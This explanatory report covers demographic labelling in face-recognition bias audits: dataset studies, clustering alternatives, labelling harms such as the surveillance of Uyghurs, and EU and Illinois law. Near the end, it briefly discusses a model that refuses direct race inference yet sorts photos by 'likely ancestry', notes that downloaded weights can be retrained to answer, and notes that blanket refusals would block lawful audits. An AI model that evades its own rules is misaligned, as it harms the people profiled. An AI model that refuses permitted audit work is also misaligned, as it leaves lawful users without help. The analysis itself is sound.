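Hair also helped to explain a gap in face verification, the task of deciding whether two pictures show the same person. At a threshold that accepted one false match in a thousand, the FaceNet model recognised 60 percent of matching pairs for people who use "she" and 82 percent for people who use "he". Xiang and colleagues traced the gap to more varied hairstyles among the first group. A developer could respond by making the system less sensitive to changes of hairstyle, without collecting more pictures of women.

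FHIBE also has the labels needed to separate skin tone from ancestry, which Gender Shades lacked. Xiang and colleagues compared each model's best and worst groups, and found much larger gaps when they defined groups by tone and ancestry together than by either alone. In several face detection tests, the worst results were for people with African ancestry and light skin. An audit that used tone alone would have grouped them with other lighter-skinned people.

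Part of that increase may come from the method, because dividing people into more and smaller groups tends to widen the measured gap between the groups with the best and worst results, even if a system treats everyone alike. The researchers required at least ten people per group and a statistically significant difference, which removes many chance findings, but the largest gaps can still be overestimates. Overexposure could also make someone's skin look lighter and their face harder to detect.

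Tests of software that finds people in pictures gave opposite results by skin tone on FHIBE and on FACET, whose annotators labelled perceived skin tone on the Monk scale. One model, Faster R-CNN, scored 0.81 for people with the lightest skin and 0.79 for those with the darkest on FACET, but 0.88 and 0.92 on FHIBE. The score measures how completely the model finds people, with a maximum of 1.

Xiang and colleagues found that the model did better when more of the body was visible. Among FHIBE images that showed many points on the body, its scores did not differ significantly by skin tone. So neither dataset's gap is good evidence of how skin colour itself affects the model. Pose and framing also helped explain differences between countries. The model did better on FHIBE's pictures from Angola than on those from Morocco, but the Angolan pictures also typically showed more of the body and had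 the person closer to the camera.

### How much FHIBE can support

FHIBE's labels for age, pronouns, ancestry subregion and skin tone form 1,234 groups when combined, with a median of nine images per group. Most participants submitted several pictures, so nine images may show only one or two people. Even if all nine showed different people, a system that made no errors on them could have a true error rate as high as 28 percent. Auditors can use the detailed groups to look for problems, but they need to merge many groups to estimate an error rate.

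Only 4.4 percent of FHIBE's images, or roughly 450, come from Europe, compared with 44.7 percent from Africa. This helps to correct the imbalance in older datasets such as FACET, where about half the images come from Europe. But it makes FHIBE a weak test of how a product will perform in, say, Polish homes and streets. These percentages refer to where people took the pictures. A larger share of the people pictured have European ancestry, but a photo of a Polish woman in Nairobi is little help in testing performance in European settings.

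Pronouns and ancestry are also proxies. Someone who uses "she" may be a woman or a nonbinary person, and the label doesn't distinguish trans women from other women. The main results compare only "she" and "he", so they don't cover people who use neither. But participants at least chose these labels themselves, and Sony's terms forbid using the dataset to train a gender or race classifier.

### Similarity and clusters instead of categories

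Some researchers avoid demographic labels for individual faces. In *A View from Somewhere* (2023), Andrews, Joniak and Xiang showed people three faces at a time and asked which was least like the other two. They used more than 600,000 answers to train a model that places each face along continuous dimensions, so that faces people considered similar are close together. The model also estimated how much weight each annotator gave to each dimension.

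An auditor can use these positions to check whether a dataset contains many near-identical faces, or whether a system's errors increase along a dimension, without anyone having to decide whether a Balochi man is white or South Asian. But annotators may judge similarity partly by perceived race or gender, so the dimensions can reproduce those categories without naming them. Different annotators might also produce a different map.

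*Stable Bias* (2023), by Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, uses clustering to audit image generators. The researchers generated portraits from prompts that named various ethnicities and genders. Software grouped these portraits by visual similarity, without assigning each a race or gender. The researchers then generated portraits of people in different occupations, matched each to the nearest cluster, and compared the mix of clusters across occupations.

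This method can show that a generator's pictures of chief executives are less varied than its pictures of cleaners. To identify who is missing, however, the researchers must check which ethnicities and genders were named in the prompts for each cluster. Interpreting the results therefore still depends on those categories, and on how the generator depicts those groups. Using a small number of clusters may also merge groups that a larger number would separate.

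All these alternatives are harder to use when a law or regulator requires results for a protected group, such as Black people or women.

| Method | What an auditor can report | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Skin tone | Error rate for steps 7 to 10 | Covers several races and omits lighter-skinned Black people |
| Pronouns | Error rate for people who use "she" | May include nonbinary people and cannot identify trans women |
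| Ancestry | Error rate for people with African ancestry | May include Egyptians and white South Africans |
| Face similarity | Errors increase along one dimension | No point on the dimension where a protected group begins |
| Clustering | Error rate for one cluster | Members of a protected group may be in several clusters |

Suppose a face recognition system fails on 12 percent of the people in one cluster and 3 percent of everyone else, and that most people in the cluster are Black. The auditor can't report 12 percent as the error rate for Black people. If 400 of the 1,000 Black people in the test are in the cluster and 600 are outside it, and errors are unrelated to race within each group, the error rate for Black people is 6.6 percent. To calculate this, the auditor needs to know how many Black people are outside the cluster, which requires asking at least a sample of the people in the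 test about their race.

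## Legal and ethical limits on labelling people

An auditor who asks people their race, or guesses it from their pictures, has to store the resulting labels. Auditors can use these labels to show that a system fails Black people more often than others. But the labels can also misdescribe people, reveal something they kept private, or help someone single them out. Leaving the labels out lowers the risk of exposure but prevents auditors from measuring the discrimination.

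### A bank that does not know its customers' race

Suppose a European bank's app compares each customer's selfie with the photograph on an identity document. Of 10,000 genuine customers, 1,000 are Black. The app wrongly rejects 80 of them and 120 of the other 9,000. The bank has no data on race, so it sees only the overall error rate of 2 percent. With correct race labels, it would see error rates of 8 percent for Black customers and 1.3 percent for everyone else.

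Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 people from 26 organisations for *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*. Most worked for technology companies, and most were in the United States. Almost all described missing demographic data as a serious barrier to testing for bias. Companies that collected their own data usually had data on gender and age, but few had data on race outside employment, healthcare and some financial services. One interviewee said that colleagues asked "Where's race?" after every assessment.

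Privacy law was only part of the reason companies avoided collecting data on traits such as race. Some feared that a measured disparity would become evidence against them in court, particularly if they had no plan to fix it. A bank that never collects data on race can't easily be accused of having known about a disparity. Other companies expected customers to distrust the question, and response rates to optional surveys were low.

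US lenders must collect demographic data for mortgages but are nearly barred from collecting it for other credit, so some estimate race from surnames and addresses. Compliance staff keep the estimates, test each finished model for discrimination and send it back to the engineers if it fails. The engineers never see the estimates, which makes it harder for them to cheat on the test but also harder to find the cause of a failure.

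In *Racial categories in machine learning*, Benthall and Haynes (2018) argue that racial categories are rankings that states and institutions created, so a system that uses them treats an unequal status as a personal trait. They also argue that a system that ignores race will reproduce the inequality already in its data. They propose looking for segregation instead. For each person, software would record features related to appearance, social class and national origin. It would add these up by neighbourhood, find the combination of features on which neighbourhoods differ most, and divide people according to their score on that combination. An auditor could then compare the resulting groups without labelling anyone Black or white.

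Suppose the method puts 1,500 of the bank's customers in one group, that 600 of them are Black, and that the app's errors depend only on whether a customer is Black.

| Groups compared | First group rejected | Everyone else rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% overall | |
| Black customers and everyone else | 8.0% | 1.3% |
| Segregated group and everyone else | 4.0% | 1.6% |

The bank would notice a problem but greatly underestimate it. It would also need to collect information about class and origin it may not have had before, so avoiding racial labels would not necessarily protect privacy. Benthall and Haynes had not built or tested the method. They point out that the method might find groups nobody recognises as races, and they consider this a benefit because it could uncover discrimination that no official category covers.

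Hanna and colleagues agree with their account of the problem but reject this solution. People still sort one another by race, so replacing race with "race-like" groups avoids what an auditor needs to measure. A measure of residential segregation may also be a poor guide to schools, courts or, in this case, a phone camera. Readers would probably interpret the new groups as races anyway.

Hanna and colleagues would still use race to compare error rates, provided the auditor justifies the categories and chooses the aspect of race relevant to the system. For the bank, that might be skin tone as well as self-reported race. They are more critical of making equal rates the goal. The bank could equalise its error rates by rejecting 8 percent of customers in every group, which would not help any Black customers. Equal rates can also have unequal effects if one group lives further from a branch where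 staff could check a passport.

They add that some systems are objectionable even without a comparison between groups. They cite a study of predictive policing in 13 US jurisdictions, nine of which had fed their systems data produced while the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. The problem could be seen without labelling anyone's race. Likewise, if the bank had tested its app only on head office staff, that would be reason enough to delay it. But the bank can't learn from such evidence how many Black customers the app rejects, so a labelled sample remains the best option for this audit.

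### Misgendering, exposure and the idea of natural races

Advice about demographic labels often concentrates on accuracy, which addresses only some of the harm.

Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed 13 transgender people for *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism* (2018). The participants' attitudes to automatic gender recognition were overwhelmingly negative, and they questioned whether software could recognise gender at all. Three of them designed technology, so unfamiliarity with such systems is a poor explanation for their attitudes. The sample is too small to show how common these views are, but the participants objected to more than error rates.

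The same researchers give an everyday example in *Gender is personal* (2018). A Norwegian pizzeria had an advertising screen that used a hidden camera to classify customers by gender, and it showed salad to women and meat dishes to men. Customers found out when the software crashed and displayed its code. An error there led to the wrong advertisement, but at a security gate it could lead to a search. The researchers also note that people who don't match stereotypes of men and women already face discrimination, so such an error may add to what they experience elsewhere.

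A correct label can do more damage than a wrong one. In April 2019 *The New York Times* reported that Chinese police were using face recognition to pick out Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority from the Xinjiang region, by their appearance. In one month, a system in the city of Sanmenxia ran 500,000 checks on whether residents were Uyghurs. In December 2020 the surveillance research company IPVM and *The Washington Post* described a Huawei document about a test of software from Megvii, another Chinese company. The features tested included an alarm for Uyghur faces. Huawei said this was only a test. Megvii also makes Face++, which was used to label race in the RFW dataset.

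More accurate software would have made the police system more dangerous to Uyghurs, though its errors would also have harmed people it mistook for Uyghurs. Software that predicts sexual orientation raises the same problem, which is why Wang and Kosinski presented their experiment as a warning. Benthall and Haynes similarly argue that even if someone collects racial labels to fight racism, another person can use them for the opposite purpose.

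Labels can also make a category seem natural. Benthall and Haynes describe two US citizenship cases from a time when the law reserved naturalisation largely for white people. In 1922 the Supreme Court turned down Takao Ozawa, a Japanese man, because he was "clearly of a race which is not Caucasian". In 1923 it changed the test it relied on and turned down Bhagat Singh Thind, who was born in Punjab, on the grounds that he was Caucasian but not white. RFW, built nearly a century later, has separate groups called "Caucasian" and "Indian", and its files don't mention that history.

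| Harm | Example | Effect of greater accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong label | A screen treats a trans woman as a man | Usually less harm |
| A correct label without consent | A police camera identifies a Uyghur | More harm |
| A category that seems natural | Users take "Caucasian" for a biological group | Little benefit, and high scores may strengthen the belief |

The evidence that racial labels lead people to think of races as natural is mostly historical. Neither Benthall and Haynes nor Hanna and colleagues measured whether a table of error rates by race has this effect on its readers. Recording who assigned a label, when and in what circumstances, as Benthall and Haynes recommend, is an easy precaution, but it would not help someone whom the police can already find by searching for the label.

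### What the EU bans

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has prohibited some uses of biometric categorisation, in which software sorts people by physical or behavioural data such as their faces, voices or movements. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 28* lists the traits that such software may not be used to infer about individuals: race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation. Companies that break the rule can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

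Gender is not on the list, so the prohibition would not cover the pizzeria's screen, though it would cover a screen that guessed customers' race. Gender recognition may still count as "high-risk" under another part of the Act, which allows such systems if they meet extra requirements. Data-protection and discrimination law also apply. This is still a considerable gap for the people Hamidi and colleagues interviewed, who objected to gender inference.

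The European Commission has published non-binding guidelines on how it interprets the prohibitions, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Prohibited practices*. The law firm CMS summarises some of their examples in *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*. One banned system would use people's uploaded photographs to decide which political messages to send them. Another "claims to be capable" of telling someone's race from their voice. That wording suggests that a seller can't escape the ban by showing that the product works badly. This matters for sexual orientation because a wrong guess can also endanger someone.

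The guidelines also describe two exclusions. One covers categorisation that is a minor, technically necessary part of another commercial service. The other covers labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets. This second exclusion keeps many bias audits legal, as the examples below show.

| Activity | Does the prohibition apply? |
|---|---|
| A shop's camera infers customers' race to choose advertisements | Yes |
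| The same camera infers only their gender | No |
| An app claims to tell from a selfie whether someone is gay | Yes |
| A developer's classifier labels race in lawfully acquired test images | No, because of the exclusion for datasets |
| Online workers label race in the same images | No, because people assign the labels |
| A classifier labels the race of entirely invented faces | Probably not, because the faces belong to nobody |

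The scope of this exclusion depends heavily on the meaning of "lawfully acquired". A Flickr user's licence may determine whether a researcher can copy a photograph, but not whether the people in it agreed to biometric analysis. CMS also lists law enforcement as a possible use of datasets under this exclusion. A police force that sorted a lawfully acquired photo archive by race might therefore try to rely on the exclusion, although separate EU rules limit when police can process such data.

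### Sensitive data and bias testing in late 2026

Labelling that the AI Act allows may still break data-protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data about racial or ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Organisations may process such data only under specific exceptions, such as explicit consent. Gender and age do not get this protection, which fits what Andrus and colleagues heard about the data companies held. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that the protection applies whether or not the information is correct, so it also covers wrong guesses.

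The EU's AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems, roughly the companies that develop them, use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced that rule with Article 4a, which also covers providers of other AI systems and models, and the organisations that deploy any of them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359)*. The bank could now rely on Article 4a if the app's errors might amount to unlawful discrimination, but the bank would have to meet every condition in the table.

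| Condition in Article 4a | What it might mean for the bank |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | Explain why a test on generated faces isn't enough |
| Limits on reuse, with strong security and pseudonymisation | Store race under a code, away from customers' names, and never use it for marketing |
| Strictly controlled and documented access | Let only a few compliance staff see the labels |
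| No transfer to other parties and no access for them | Send the app's developer error rates, not labelled selfies |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends | Keep the totals but delete each customer's race |
| Written reasons | Record why race was strictly necessary |

These conditions suit a private test better than a public dataset. A company relying on Article 4a could not publish its labelled faces for other researchers to check, whereas FairFace's are public. The deletion rule also conflicts with the scientific reasons for keeping old labels. If the developer releases a new version of the app a year later, the bank may have to collect everyone's race again to see whether the gap has returned.

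The EU's data-protection authorities supported the aim of making the Act easier to apply, but warned that this must not weaken fundamental rights and raised concerns about the wider use of sensitive data, Mondaq reports. The Commission had proposed allowing this use where "necessary", but Parliament and the member states raised the threshold to "strictly necessary", according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi still counts sensitive data among the areas where the final law weakens or complicates safeguards.

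Article 4a permits the newly covered organisations to run these tests but does not require them to. The fear of liability that Andrus and colleagues described remains. A bank that preferred not to know its error rate for Black customers before July 2026 now has a weaker legal excuse for not testing, but it still has much the same incentive to avoid finding out.

A separate proposal would change the GDPR itself by adding an exception for sensitive data that ends up in AI training sets. A large web collection, for example, might contain captions about people's religion or sexuality that nobody had looked for. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* distinguishes this exception from Article 4a, which covers the deliberate use of sensitive data to test for bias. Rudl (2026) reports in *Digitaler Omnibus* that the member states agreed on their position on the wider data package on 21 October 2026,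 but that position was not yet law, so developers could not treat the exception as settled.

### Diversity in Faces and the Illinois lawsuits

Illinois has some of the strongest legal limits on face datasets in the United States. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to give people written notice and get their written consent before collecting scans of their face geometry. People can sue violators themselves, for $1,000 if the violation was negligent or $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional.

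IBM released the Diversity in Faces dataset in January 2019 to help researchers make face recognition fairer. It contained almost a million Flickr photographs, with annotations that included measured distances between parts of the face. In March 2019, NBC News reported that people in the pictures had not known about the dataset. Illinois residents sued IBM in January 2020 under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act. IBM argued that the law does not cover photographs, but a federal judge let most of the case, *Vance v. IBM*, go ahead that September.

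The plaintiffs also sued companies that had obtained the dataset. In October 2022 a federal judge in Washington state ruled for Microsoft and Amazon because they had not handled it mainly in Illinois. The protection therefore depends on where a company handles the data as well as on consent, so a person in Chicago may have a claim against whoever measured her face but not against a company that downloaded the measurements elsewhere.

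Such a dataset could be expensive even if only a small share of the people pictured lived in Illinois. If 10,000 of them did, damages at the two statutory rates would come to $10 million or $50 million. Not counting staff time, Sony spent far less than that to build FHIBE with everyone's consent.

The Illinois law covers facial measurements but not demographic labels such as "Black" or "female", so removing those labels from Diversity in Faces would not have solved IBM's legal problem. Under this law, an auditor who replaces race labels with detailed facial measurements may face more risk than one who hires people to label race. Hanna and colleagues also object to such measurements on ethical grounds. They warn that categories based on facial dimensions, as in IBM's dataset, could revive the old pseudoscience of judging character from the face.

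### Rules that AI developers set themselves

Developers can also limit what their own models infer. In 2023, when OpenAI released a version of GPT-4 that could read images, it said it had made the model refuse most requests to infer sensitive traits such as race. A company can apply a rule like this everywhere it sells its model, including in countries with no equivalent of the EU's prohibition.

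Other models do answer such questions. The vision-language models used to produce the LAION-400M labels and Seo and colleagues' scores all judged people's apparent race. Neither study tested refusals, since the researchers wanted answers, but both show that many other models remain available when one company sets a rule. Anyone who can download a model's weights can also retrain it to answer.

Testing a model's compliance would take more than a direct question. A model might refuse to tell an employer an applicant's race, yet sort applicants' photographs by "likely ancestry" or mention race when asked to describe one. An employer who used it this way would probably be breaking the EU's prohibition, whatever the developer's policy said. But a model that refused every such request would be useless to an auditor who wanted to label a lawful test set, so developers have to consider a request's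 purpose as well as its wording.

### Where the limits fall in practice

The most useful distinction is between labels used to test a system and labels the system assigns to the public. The recruitment companies that Andrus and colleagues interviewed generally used labelled data to reduce discrimination before deployment and kept the labels out of the deployed product. The bank could also test whether its app fails Black customers without training the app to classify customers by race. Someone has to keep enforcing this separation, because a classifier that labels race in a test set could run on a street camera without any change to its code.

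Results about groups are generally safer than labels on individuals. Some of the people Andrus and colleagues interviewed thought that a statement such as "40 percent of this dataset is women" might avoid much of the indignity of classifying each person. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* make a similar distinction in their section on predicting crime. They treat a forecast for an area as outside that prohibition in principle, but regard applying a group profile to a particular person as profiling that may fall within it.

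A group figure can still put individuals in danger. According to the 2019 *New York Times* report, the Chinese company CloudWalk advertised a system that would alert the police if the number of Uyghurs in a neighbourhood rose from one to six within 20 days. Someone also has to label individuals to produce most group figures, so the auditor needs to delete or anonymise those labels afterwards.

Fictional characters have no privacy to protect, but a classifier that estimates a character's race from a film analyses the face of a living performer. A person who labels the character from the script avoids this problem, provided the data file keeps the character's label separate from the actor's name.
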